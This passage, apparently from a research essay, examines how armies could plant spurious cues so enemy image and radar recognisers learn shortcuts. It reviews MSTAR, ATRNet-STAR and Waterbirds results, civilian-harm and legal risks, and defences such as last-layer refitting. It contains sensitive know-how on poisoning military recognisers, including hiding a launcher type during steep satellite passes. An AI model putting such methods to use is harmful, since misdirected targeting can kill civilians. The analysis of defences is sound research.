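All these rules assume a human enemy who forms a belief. It is unclear how they apply when only software sees the disguise and no officer considers whether the target is protected. An army that relied on this gap would take a legal risk, because the people it attacked would still have lost the benefit of a rule meant to protect both sides.

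### Harm to civilians who match the cue

A lawful cue can still endanger civilians once a model has learned it. Suppose real air-defence launchers always appear beside a civilian fuel tanker, and the rival's recogniser learns to count a nearby tanker as 19-to-1 evidence of a launcher. A farm lorry whose blurred outline favours "launcher" 2 to 1 would score 67% alone, but 97% when parked beside a tanker at a filling station. The recogniser makes this error wherever lorries and tankers stand together, mostly far from any launcher and often on the territory of the army that planted the cue.

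Pairing a civilian vehicle such as a van with decoys can still endanger civilians, though it looks safer because the model learns to discount whatever stands beside the van. The deception later places real launchers next to vans, and once the rival notices and retrains, the model treats a van as a sign of a real target. Civilians who still drive vans after the deception ends could then be mistaken for targets.

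The attacker must still, by law, do everything feasible to verify a target and, in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. This does not release the other side from its own duty to take constant care to spare civilians in its military operations. Conti recommends applying such principles as policy even in peacetime, when they are not binding, and wants any trigger hidden in a poisoned model to work only in clearly defined military situations. A planted pairing can't meet that condition if its cue is an object that civilians also use, because the army can't control where else the object appears.

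Conti adds that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States, especially with evidence of interference. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that an attempt to fool one targeting system can lead to civilian deaths, economic losses or escalation, because militaries increasingly mix their own data with commercial and public sources.

An army can avoid much of the risk to civilians by choosing cues that only soldiers produce, such as a particular formation, a type of earth bank or a net in an unusual pattern. Tree lines and open fields are lawful and cheap to use as cues, but farmers also park their machinery there.

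## MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR: radar images in which the ground identifies the vehicle

Teachers of machine learning like to warn students with a story, probably untrue, about an army that trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs that the researchers held back, but fails on a new set. All the original tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. If true, this would be the earliest known case of a military recogniser learning a shortcut.

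The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published that version in 1992. According to the blog post *Detecting Tanks*, they called it a legend and gave no source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many other retellings. They disagree on the date, which ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the sunny pictures were the ones with tanks or the ones without. In one version, the pictures differed because a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. None of the retellings leads back to a report of the experiment.

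The most likely origin is a remark at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to find tanks. He said he had stood up and pointed out that the pictures with tanks were obviously taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. He did not claim that anyone had checked. The essay suggests that the talk was about an early 1960s project in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports.

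There are documented cases of the same fault. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described one of his projects, in which students photographed insects in alcohol, one species group at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, and the software learned to recognize the bubbles. The best-documented military case involves the most widely used data in radar recognition.

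### Ten vehicles on grass

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a collection of radar images from a US military research programme of the 1990s. The public part shows ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still rely on MSTAR.

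Each image is a small square with one vehicle in the middle. Behind the vehicle is a dark shadow where the radar beam could not reach, and around both is clutter, the radar term for echoes from the ground. In MSTAR the ground is flat grass. Engineers usually train a recogniser on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. The vehicles are the same in both sets, and the ground is largely the same too. Liu and colleagues note that the programme used three grassland sites but that most of the public images come from one. Neural networks now score about 99% on this test.

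Two simple experiments can show how much of that score depends on the vehicle. A background-only test trains and tests a network on images with the vehicle masked out, and a target-only test does the same with everything else masked out. In a single-author preprint, Shaya ran both on MSTAR with ConvNeXt, a modern image network. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame 16 pixels wide. The network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time from this frame, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% on the central 64 by 64 pixels alone. The network's three scores are averages over three training runs.

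Most of the information must come from the grass rather than from parts of the vehicle's shadow that the mask missed. With the radar this low, a shadow is three to four times as long as the vehicle is high, so it can extend beyond a small mask. But when Shaya enlarged the masked square from 64 pixels across to 96, which should hide far more of the shadow, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 73.3%. A small network that he trained from scratch also reached 61.8% from the frame alone, so the effect does not depend on a large modern model.

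Masking also changes the image, since no real radar picture has a black square in the middle. Shaya limited this problem by using the same mask in training and testing, so that the network could get used to it, and by making the square the same size for every vehicle, so that it did not reveal the vehicle's dimensions. The target-only test still includes background. Vehicles in MSTAR measure roughly 40 by 40 pixels, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023), so about 60% of a 64-by-64 square is shadow and grass.

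The essay on the tank legend argues that a modern network would be unlikely to learn the weather, because engineers now even out the brightness of images, shift and flip them during training, and start from networks already trained on many varied photographs. Shaya took all these precautions. They probably protect a network against differences in overall brightness, but they did not stop Shaya's network from learning what the grass around each vehicle looks like.

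### Whether a network uses the grass

The background-only result shows that the grass around a vehicle contains enough information to identify it. It does not show that a network trained on whole images relies on that information, and the background is hardly needed when the centre of the image alone gives 98.5% accuracy. For more than twenty years, researchers have been collecting evidence on whether networks trained on whole images rely on the background.

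*ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared MSTAR with a set of radar images from the British company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, this paper and a 2005 follow-up found that several recognition methods scored well because the same clutter appeared in the training and test images, and warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. Neural networks did not yet dominate the field, so the weakness is not peculiar to them. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) repeated the warning, noting that some methods had classified MSTAR images well with the targets hidden. It presented a new set of images made from scale models in a laboratory.

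Shaya also describes several later experiments on networks trained on whole images. In 2018, two researchers used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the answer, and found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Belloni's group later removed the clutter from a trained network's test images, which cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. These falls probably overstate the network's dependence on either region, because it had not been trained on images with a piece missing. Geng and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which they replaced the grass with other real clutter and left the vehicle alone, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

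Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the influence of each region with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the target (T), its shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle. The researchers replaced regions with faint noise in every possible combination and recorded the score, v, each time. The credit due to the clutter is the average rise in the score when the clutter is restored, weighted as follows:

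φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(TC) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(SC) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(TSC) − v(TS)]

The first term is for adding the clutter back to an image of only noise, and the last is for adding it back to an image that already shows the vehicle and its shadow. The calculation for the other regions is the same.

Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%. It was larger than the vehicle's share in four of the eight, although all of them scored between 93% and 98% on the ordinary test. Clutter had the largest share in the network with the highest test accuracy, a smaller version of ConvNeXt. These percentages measure contributions to the network's internal score, not to its accuracy, and they depend somewhat on the noise used to replace a missing region. Even so, they leave little doubt that networks trained on MSTAR use the grass around a vehicle to help identify it.

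Li and colleagues traced part of the cause to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. Each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own typical ratio, which is nearly the same in the training and test images. Even on flat grassland, the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echo. Shaya points out that the collection details that might explain the pattern are not public, but one would expect it if the crew had parked each type on its own patch of grass.

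To test the explanation, Li and colleagues randomly brightened or dimmed the clutter so that every vehicle type had a similar range of ratios. This reduced the clutter's influence, but the larger networks still relied partly on the grass, apparently on its texture. An engineer who suspects a planted pairing would have the same difficulty if tree lines differ from open fields in several ways, because equalising the suspicious feature would leave the others for the network to use.

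### Forty vehicles in five scenes

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset partly to replace MSTAR and its single kind of ground. They and Li and colleagues are overlapping groups at China's National University of Defense Technology. Researchers at a military university in China, the country that most worries the American writers on deception, have therefore both documented this weakness and published a way to measure it.

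A drone carrying radar imaged 40 civilian vehicles, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks, at four depression angles between 15° and 60° in five scenes: a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. All 40 vehicles appear in the city, at the factory and on the sandstone, and 11 of them also appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. The team also moved each vehicle away from the centre of its image by a random amount. The public release has 97,375 distinct images, each in two versions.

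The standard test uses a random 70% of the images for training and the other 30% for testing. Shaya's network reached 90.8% on whole images and 87.3% with only a square around the vehicle visible. With that square blanked out, it reached 63.3%, while guessing would give 2.5%. He also trained a network on the position of the blank square alone, to check whether the vehicle's place in the image revealed its type. That network scored 5.2%, so position accounts for little of the 63.3%.

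The five scenes did not break the link between a vehicle and its surroundings, even though every vehicle appears on several kinds of ground. The random split is a likely explanation. The drone flew round the site and photographed each parked vehicle from many sides, so splitting the images at random puts some views of a parking place in the training set and neighbouring views of the same place in the test set. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues moved vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, but not often, because of the cost.

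If this is right, the network learned dozens of parking places rather than a general rule such as "buses stand on sand", and what it learned is useless once the vehicle moves. Similarly, if an army always parks its launchers at the same few sites, the enemy's recogniser may learn those sites instead of the tree lines the army meant it to learn.

### The same vehicles on new ground

Liu and colleagues also provide a harder test, in which the network trains on the two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and must recognise the vehicles in the city, at the factory and in the woods. Shaya repeated his masking tests on it. The table gives ConvNeXt's accuracy in all his main experiments, in per cent.

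| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle masked out | Only the square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, scenes used in training | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

On held-out images from the training scenes, the network could identify three in four vehicles from the ground alone. In the new scenes, the background-only score fell to 6.9%, little better than the 5.2% from the position of the mask alone. A network that saw whole images scored 8 percentage points lower in the new scenes than one that saw only the square around the vehicle. Blanking out the wider surroundings helped in the city, at the factory and in the woods.

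This resembles a switch because the vehicles are the same physical objects, but a cue that used to identify them no longer does, and the network cannot detect the change. An engineer who tested it only on held-out images from the sandstone and the bare soil would have measured 96.8% accuracy.

The 8 points are only a small part of the loss. Between the old scenes and the new ones, accuracy fell by 74 points on whole images and by 64 on the square alone, so most of the loss came from inside the square, where the vehicle is. Liu and colleagues explain that buildings and roadside trees can put a vehicle in radar shadow, and that echoes from nearby trees can land on top of its image, an effect called layover. Moving a vehicle from open ground to a wood therefore changes how the vehicle itself looks to radar. The 80-pixel-wide square also contains a good deal of unfamiliar ground, because a typical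 vehicle takes up a box of only 45 by 45 pixels.

The experiment also doesn't show why the surroundings lowered accuracy. The network may have learned false links between ground and vehicle that led it to wrong answers, or it may have been confused by strong echoes from walls and trees of a kind it had never seen. Liu and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, that networks trained on simple ground have trouble separating a vehicle from complex clutter. The difference matters to an army planning a switch, because the enemy's training images will already include both kinds of surroundings. Neither will be unfamiliar to the network, so only a learned link can cause the error. Roder and Schweighofer's experiment with synthetic vehicles models a switch more closely in this respect, though less realistically in others.

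In both radar datasets, the links between ground and vehicle arose by accident, and no one tried to make them strong or consistent. There were no decoys, so the networks only had to tell real vehicles apart, not real ones from fakes. Moving to new scenes also scrambles the old links, so a network that relies on the ground is led to more or less arbitrary types. An army would instead reverse the links to lead the network to one particular wrong answer. If the vehicle looks equally clear in both cases, the deliberate reversal should therefore do more harm. But the army would first have to establish a link, and MSTAR had the advantage of a single collection programme with one radar, cooperative vehicles and labels that were always right.

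### Vehicle types missing at one radar angle

Another of Shaya's experiments comes closer to pairing vehicles with a cue, although the cue is the angle of the radar instead of the ground. Recognisers in service usually draw on a library of reference images that is complete for some vehicles and has gaps for others. Shaya tested how these gaps affect recognition of the vehicles that have them.

He trained a network on images from two depression angles, for example 15° and 60°, and tested it at the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at both angles. Each of the other ten had the same total number of images, but all from the first angle. He ran the experiment four times, leaving out the second-angle images of a different ten types each time, so that each type was affected once. For comparison, he trained another network only on images from the first angle. The figures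 below are percentages for the ten types without second-angle training images, except in the comparison network's column, which covers all 40 types.

| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy when the other 30 types had them | Images given the name of one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.4 |
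| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 89.5 |

A 45° change in angle makes recognition hard in any case, and the comparison network got only 22.4% right. Adding 60° training images of the other 30 types lowered accuracy on the missing ten to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. These mistakes made up about 98% of its wrong answers, compared with about three quarters if it had guessed at random.

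Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to treat the look of a steep view as evidence about the type of vehicle. In training, half the images of each of the 30 types were steep views, but none of the images of the other ten were, so no image contradicted the inference that a steep view ruled out those ten. He did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results, including the small effect in the first row. Radar images taken at 30° and 45° look much alike, so the angle is a weaker cue there and the vehicle's own features transfer better.

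The result suggests a way to mislead a recogniser without decoys. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an army can choose which vehicles to leave in the open as each one passes. If it hid one type of launcher whenever a satellite was due to pass at a steep angle, and left its other vehicles out, the enemy would collect steep images of everything except the launcher. A recogniser trained on those images would probably mistake a launcher in a later steep image for some other vehicle. The same reasoning applies to any condition that changes how an image looks, such as snow, darkness or a different sensor.

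Shaya's figures show that this would be difficult. A 15° difference between the angles had almost no effect, so the condition would have to change the image drastically. Even a single image of the launcher at the steep angle would be a conflicting example. His experiment included no such images, so it does not show how few would repair the fault. The enemy could also find the gap without examining any pictures, by counting its images of each vehicle in each condition.

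Shaya proposes a precaution that doesn't require a better network. The radar's angle is always recorded, so the system can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each vehicle type it is considering, and send the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. His network could not flag such images itself, because it had to choose one of 40 names and could not answer "unknown". Its accuracy on the other 30 types was 69% to 86% at the same angles, so it would also have seemed reliable to someone who looked only at those types. The precaution works for recorded conditions like angle, but it can't detect a planted background unless analysts label backgrounds too.

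### Attempts to make recognisers ignore the ground

Training on more radar images may not make a model rely less on the background. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a lot of data before engineers adapt it to a particular task. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. Shaya expected that it might attend to vehicles better than ConvNeXt, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. The two did about equally well on whole images, but with the vehicle masked out SARATR-X scored higher on both datasets, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does.

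The figures show only that SARATR-X can use the background better than ConvNeXt when it has nothing else to go on. In the new scenes, blanking out the surroundings raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8, which is too close to count as a difference. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden patches teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain, but he hasn't tested this. He tried only one foundation model and one way of adapting it. Still, pretraining on radar images did not stop the model from relying on the background.

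Choosing the network with the best random-split score doesn't help either. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks, and SARATR-X and ConvNeXt came first and second on the random split, with 96.4% and 96.0%. In the new scenes they scored 19.5% and 16.5%. HDANet did best there, with 33.6%, although it scored only 89.1% on the random split. During training, HDANet also learns to outline the vehicle, which teaches it to separate the vehicle from the ground. Two networks that use the full radar signal, including its phase (the timing of the returning wave), came next. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 22.8% in the new scenes, better than Liu's, so a different training recipe alone can shift such scores by several points. With the surroundings blanked out, it reached 30.8%, close to HDANet, with no change to its design.

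Dong and colleagues tried to correct the fault inside the network. They added a second network that weights each internal feature, hoping it would give large weights to features of the vehicle and small ones to features of the ground. This raised the accuracy of four ordinary networks on MSTAR by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. It also helped when the test used a steeper radar angle or different variants of the T-72 tank.

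However, the second network learns from the same labels as the first, and the method doesn't identify which features belong to the vehicle. If the grass predicts the label, the weights can favour the grass. Dong and colleagues tested only on MSTAR, where the ground in the test images mostly matches the ground in the training images, so a higher score there doesn't prove that the network relies less on the ground. They base their claim that it does on a separate experiment, in which networks trained on tightly cropped images outperformed those trained on whole ones. Shaya's stronger network did slightly better when trained on whole images.

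Methods that change the training images have a clearer rationale. Researchers have cut the vehicles out of MSTAR images, or put them on other clutter, so that the ground no longer predicts the vehicle's type. Roder and Schweighofer repaired their network by pasting vehicles onto mixed backgrounds. Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, fading the ground in steps, or penalising a network for attending to anything outside the vehicle's outline, then comparing how well each method works when the scene changes, but he leaves these comparisons for later work.

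These remedies should work when the misleading cue lies outside the vehicle, as with a planted background or a companion vehicle, provided the engineers know where the target ends. They would do much less about a net or tarpaulin, which lies on top of the vehicle, inside the outline that the method is designed to protect. An engineer who cut out a launcher and pasted it onto new backgrounds would copy its net too.

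## Waterbirds: backgrounds assigned to classes on purpose

In the radar datasets, the link between vehicle and ground was unintended. The experiment closest to a planted pairing created such a link on purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new landscapes and chose which kind of bird would usually appear on which landscape. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, to test whether a recogniser depends on the background, and Roder and Schweighofer used it for their bird experiment.

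### Four combinations of bird and background

The birds come from a collection of nearly 12,000 photographs that includes an outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the four combinations of bird and background differ greatly in size.

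| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the training set, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds, the same evidence ratio as in the nets and tarpaulins example. The 240 mismatched birds are the conflicting images. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the background no longer helps to identify the bird. A waterbird on land in the test set is like a real launcher that has just moved to the decoys' usual setting.

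Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained on other photographs. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training images, which approximates the network's accuracy on new images from the same source. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average, so getting all of them wrong would barely lower it.

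Checking the network's accuracy on the training images would not have helped either, because it classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised these exceptions without learning enough from them to recognise other waterbirds on land.

According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script searched species names for fragments such as "tern", so it wrongly labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Some answers counted as network errors may therefore be correct, but two mislabelled species out of about 45 can't explain an error rate of 40%.

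Worst-group accuracy also varies a good deal with the details of training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 74.9% from the same type of network. When they varied settings such as the penalty on large weights, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. An army could not know which of these networks its enemy had trained, and the enemy's own engineers could not tell from the average alone.

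### Why a network relies on the background

If a network weighed each cue only by how often it is right, a good view of the bird would outweigh the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the image.

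To vary a cue's reliability separately from how easy it is to extract, the researchers created artificial data in which each example contained two hidden numbers. The first, the core cue, pointed to the correct label 90% of the time. The second, the shortcut, was right no more often than the core cue, but the researchers amplified its signal to make it easier to extract. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier, which weighs the cues only by how well they predict the label, regardless of signal strength.

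When both cues were 90% accurate, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate than the core cue. Adding layers made the bias worse, while linear networks showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simple two-layer network. The network relies more on whichever cue has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the strength of the cue's signal and *μ* is a number that rises with how often the cue is right (about 1.64 for 95% of the time and 2.33 for 99%). If the background is right 95% of the time and the bird 99%, the network relies more on the background once its signal is about 1.4 times as strong as the bird's. The derivation uses several approximations, and deployed networks are much deeper, so the 1.4 is only an illustration.

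Size is one thing that makes a cue more available in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and a small version of ResNet relied too much on the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. They then trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background matched more often, accuracy rose for birds on their usual background and fell for the others. Both changes were far larger than they would have been for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

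These results suggest that a planted background should work best when the vehicle is small in the frame and the two settings differ strongly in colour. The colour difference would not help against a thermal camera, and cropping tightly around the vehicle would remove most of the advantage of its small size.

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones (simplicity bias), and "green background" is simpler than the shape of a puffin. *Complexity Matters* found that networks learn the real feature more slowly when the shortcut is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, although they do learn it eventually. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern. After one pass through the training images, their network scored 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group, and after 300 passes it scored 60.0% in that group. Engineers often stop training early to save time or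 prevent memorisation, which here would make the recogniser depend even more on the background.

Some of that 6.7% is probably due to the imbalance between the classes rather than to the background. More than three quarters of the training images show landbirds, so a network that has learned little else can do well by guessing "landbird". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that this imbalance acts as another shortcut. When a waterbird appears on land, both the imbalance and the background push the network toward "landbird". If the enemy's training images show fewer of an army's real launchers than of its decoys, the army would benefit from the same effect when it puts a real launcher in the decoys' setting.

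The bird can also mislead a network about the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background matched in 95% of training images and 36.1% when they always matched. These results were similar to those in the ordinary task, so networks are not drawn to backgrounds in particular. A cue can mislead without filling the frame, provided it is easy enough to see.

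Cues can also reinforce each other. *Peel, Don't Whack* added a faint watermark to the Waterbirds images as another planted cue. The watermark had little effect alone, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 more points when it and the background both pointed to the wrong answer. By the same logic, an army might add a weak cue, such as the spacing between vehicles, to a strong one it is already using.

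### As the correlation approaches 100%

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often bird and background matched in the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when they matched in half of the images, which made the background uninformative. It fell to 73.8% when they matched in 95% of the images, and to 38.4% when they always matched.

They tested more steps between these extremes with coloured handwritten digits. Each of the five classes was a pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, with its own usual colour, and the rest of its images were divided evenly among the other four colours. A small network trained from scratch reached 94.5% accuracy in the worst group when colour and class were unrelated. The table gives its worst-group accuracy, in per cent, at other strengths of the link between colour and class, along with the result of a repair described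 below.

| Images in their class's usual colour | Evidence ratio of the colour | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 to 1 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 36 to 1 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 76 to 1 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | about 800 to 1 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | unlimited | 0.0 | 77.3 |

An army that keeps up a pairing 80% of the time would gain little by this measure, while one that keeps it up 99.5% of the time would do as well as one that always does. The network's accuracy falls most steeply between those two rates, and an army's actual rate is likely to be in that range. The thresholds would be different for vehicles, because colour is an exceptionally easy cue and a digit is harder to recognise than its colour. In Waterbirds, 5% of exceptions were enough to keep accuracy on the worst group above 70%.

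The test sets in these experiments reverse the pairing for only some images, whereas an army might reverse it for all of them. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of computer-generated images with planted backgrounds, reverses it for every image because its designers consider a cue harmful when it can trigger an answer without the object being there. Worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds measures much the same damage, since it counts only birds on one background.

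### Refitting the last layer

A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the landscapes in the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 94%, even for the network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

This works because of how such networks are built. Most of the layers turn an image into a list of features, 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, so the background could outweigh the bird.

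They keep the network's learned features and replace only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. For Waterbirds, this set contained about 500 images, and the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network no longer benefited from the background. Fitting a last layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with a million images.

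The repair also worked on a network that had learned its features without any conflicting images. It raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%, using sets with 56 images of each combination, or 224 in total. Kirichenko and colleagues used a separate balanced set to choose the settings, so they needed more conflicting images than that, but still only a few hundred.

This is the strongest evidence against the planter's plan. Each real launcher in the decoys' setting gives the enemy a conflicting image once an analyst labels it correctly. If the enemy notices what has happened, the first few hundred such images might be enough to repair the recogniser by retraining only part of it. The switch might then work only until the enemy has collected and labelled them.

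The repair depends heavily on features the network learned beforehand from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Without that pretraining, the repair raised accuracy in the worst group from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn good features from scratch, and an enemy with a few thousand images from an unusual sensor could have the same problem.

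The network may also fail to learn the object at all. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit was much simpler. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network used only the digit. Its accuracy was 0% in the worst group, and it kept little usable information about the vehicle. When the digit and vehicle didn't match in 1% of the training images, the network's features distinguished cars from trucks nearly as well as those of a network trained without the digits.

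### What the enemy needs to know

The usual reply is that enemy engineers can build a balanced set only if they already suspect the background, label it in each image and find enough images that break the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues note that they balanced their validation set (the images held back for choosing settings) by design, and that a typical one, split off at random, would be as skewed as the training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the size of the validation set as 1,199 images. A random split of that size would include about 14 waterbirds on land, compared with the 56 used in the smallest successful repair.

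Refitting lowers accuracy in the worst group if no exceptions are available. Roder and Schweighofer measured 90.7% in that group after refitting with exceptions. Without them, refitting gave 15.1%, less than half the score of a network they had not refitted. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, which reached 89.9%, had learned its features without exceptions but still had some for the refit.

Even with balanced images, the background still has some influence. After Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds, it still named 11.2% of such images after the background instead of the object, down from 14.8%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, in medical images, refitting can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible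 to the misleading cue.

The exceptions must also resemble the cases the model meets after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in a mismatched group between training and test, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared. If an enemy's exceptions all show one type of launcher, they might therefore protect its model less when the army makes the switch with another type.

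### Repairs without group labels

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs a group label for every training image, recording its combination of bird and background, such as "waterbird on land". During training, it gives more weight to whichever group the network is currently doing worst on. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.0% to 76.9%, because the network could still memorise every image. With stronger limits on memorising, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%.

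Other methods try to find the exceptions without labels marking them. The simplest, Just Train Twice, trains a network, then trains a second one with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, and a related method, Correct-n-Contrast, reached 88.5%, about 4 to 6 points below refitting with a balanced set. But both used group labels on the validation images to choose their settings, so someone still had to know that the background was the cue.

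Roder and Schweighofer compared several methods on the same data. For most of the methods, they used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | What the owner supplies | 5% conflicting images | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Automatic reweighting (AFR) | Nothing extra | 78.6 | 22.2 |
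| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer refitting | A balanced set | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines of the bird in 287 images | over 92 | 92 |

Automatic reweighting refits the last layer on held-back images, giving more weight to those the network classifies worst. It was 12 points behind refitting with a balanced set, and it did worse than ordinary training when there were no exceptions. Every method that relies on exceptions failed in that last column, so an army that allows no exceptions is protected against all these methods.

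Background swapping, which also repaired the vehicle network, creates its own exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, so it doesn't rely on exceptions already in the training data. Engineers mark the bird in a few hundred images, and a second network learns from these to find it in the rest. The engineers don't need to know which background goes with which class.

### Models that never saw the planted images

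An enemy could also try to avoid the problem by using a large general model without training it on its own images. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from captioned photographs and can sort images by written descriptions. A pairing planted in the enemy's training set can't affect this zero-shot use. Researchers published these Waterbirds results (in per cent) in 2026.

| Model and use | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Measured by |
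|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 74.5 | 51.3 | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 72.4 | 50.9 | Zaazou and Thomas |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 60.0 | 31.5 | Roder and Schweighofer |
| SAM 3, zero-shot | 64.1 | 38.0 | Roder and Schweighofer |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, zero-shot, told to ignore the background | 86.5 | 70.6 | Roder and Schweighofer |
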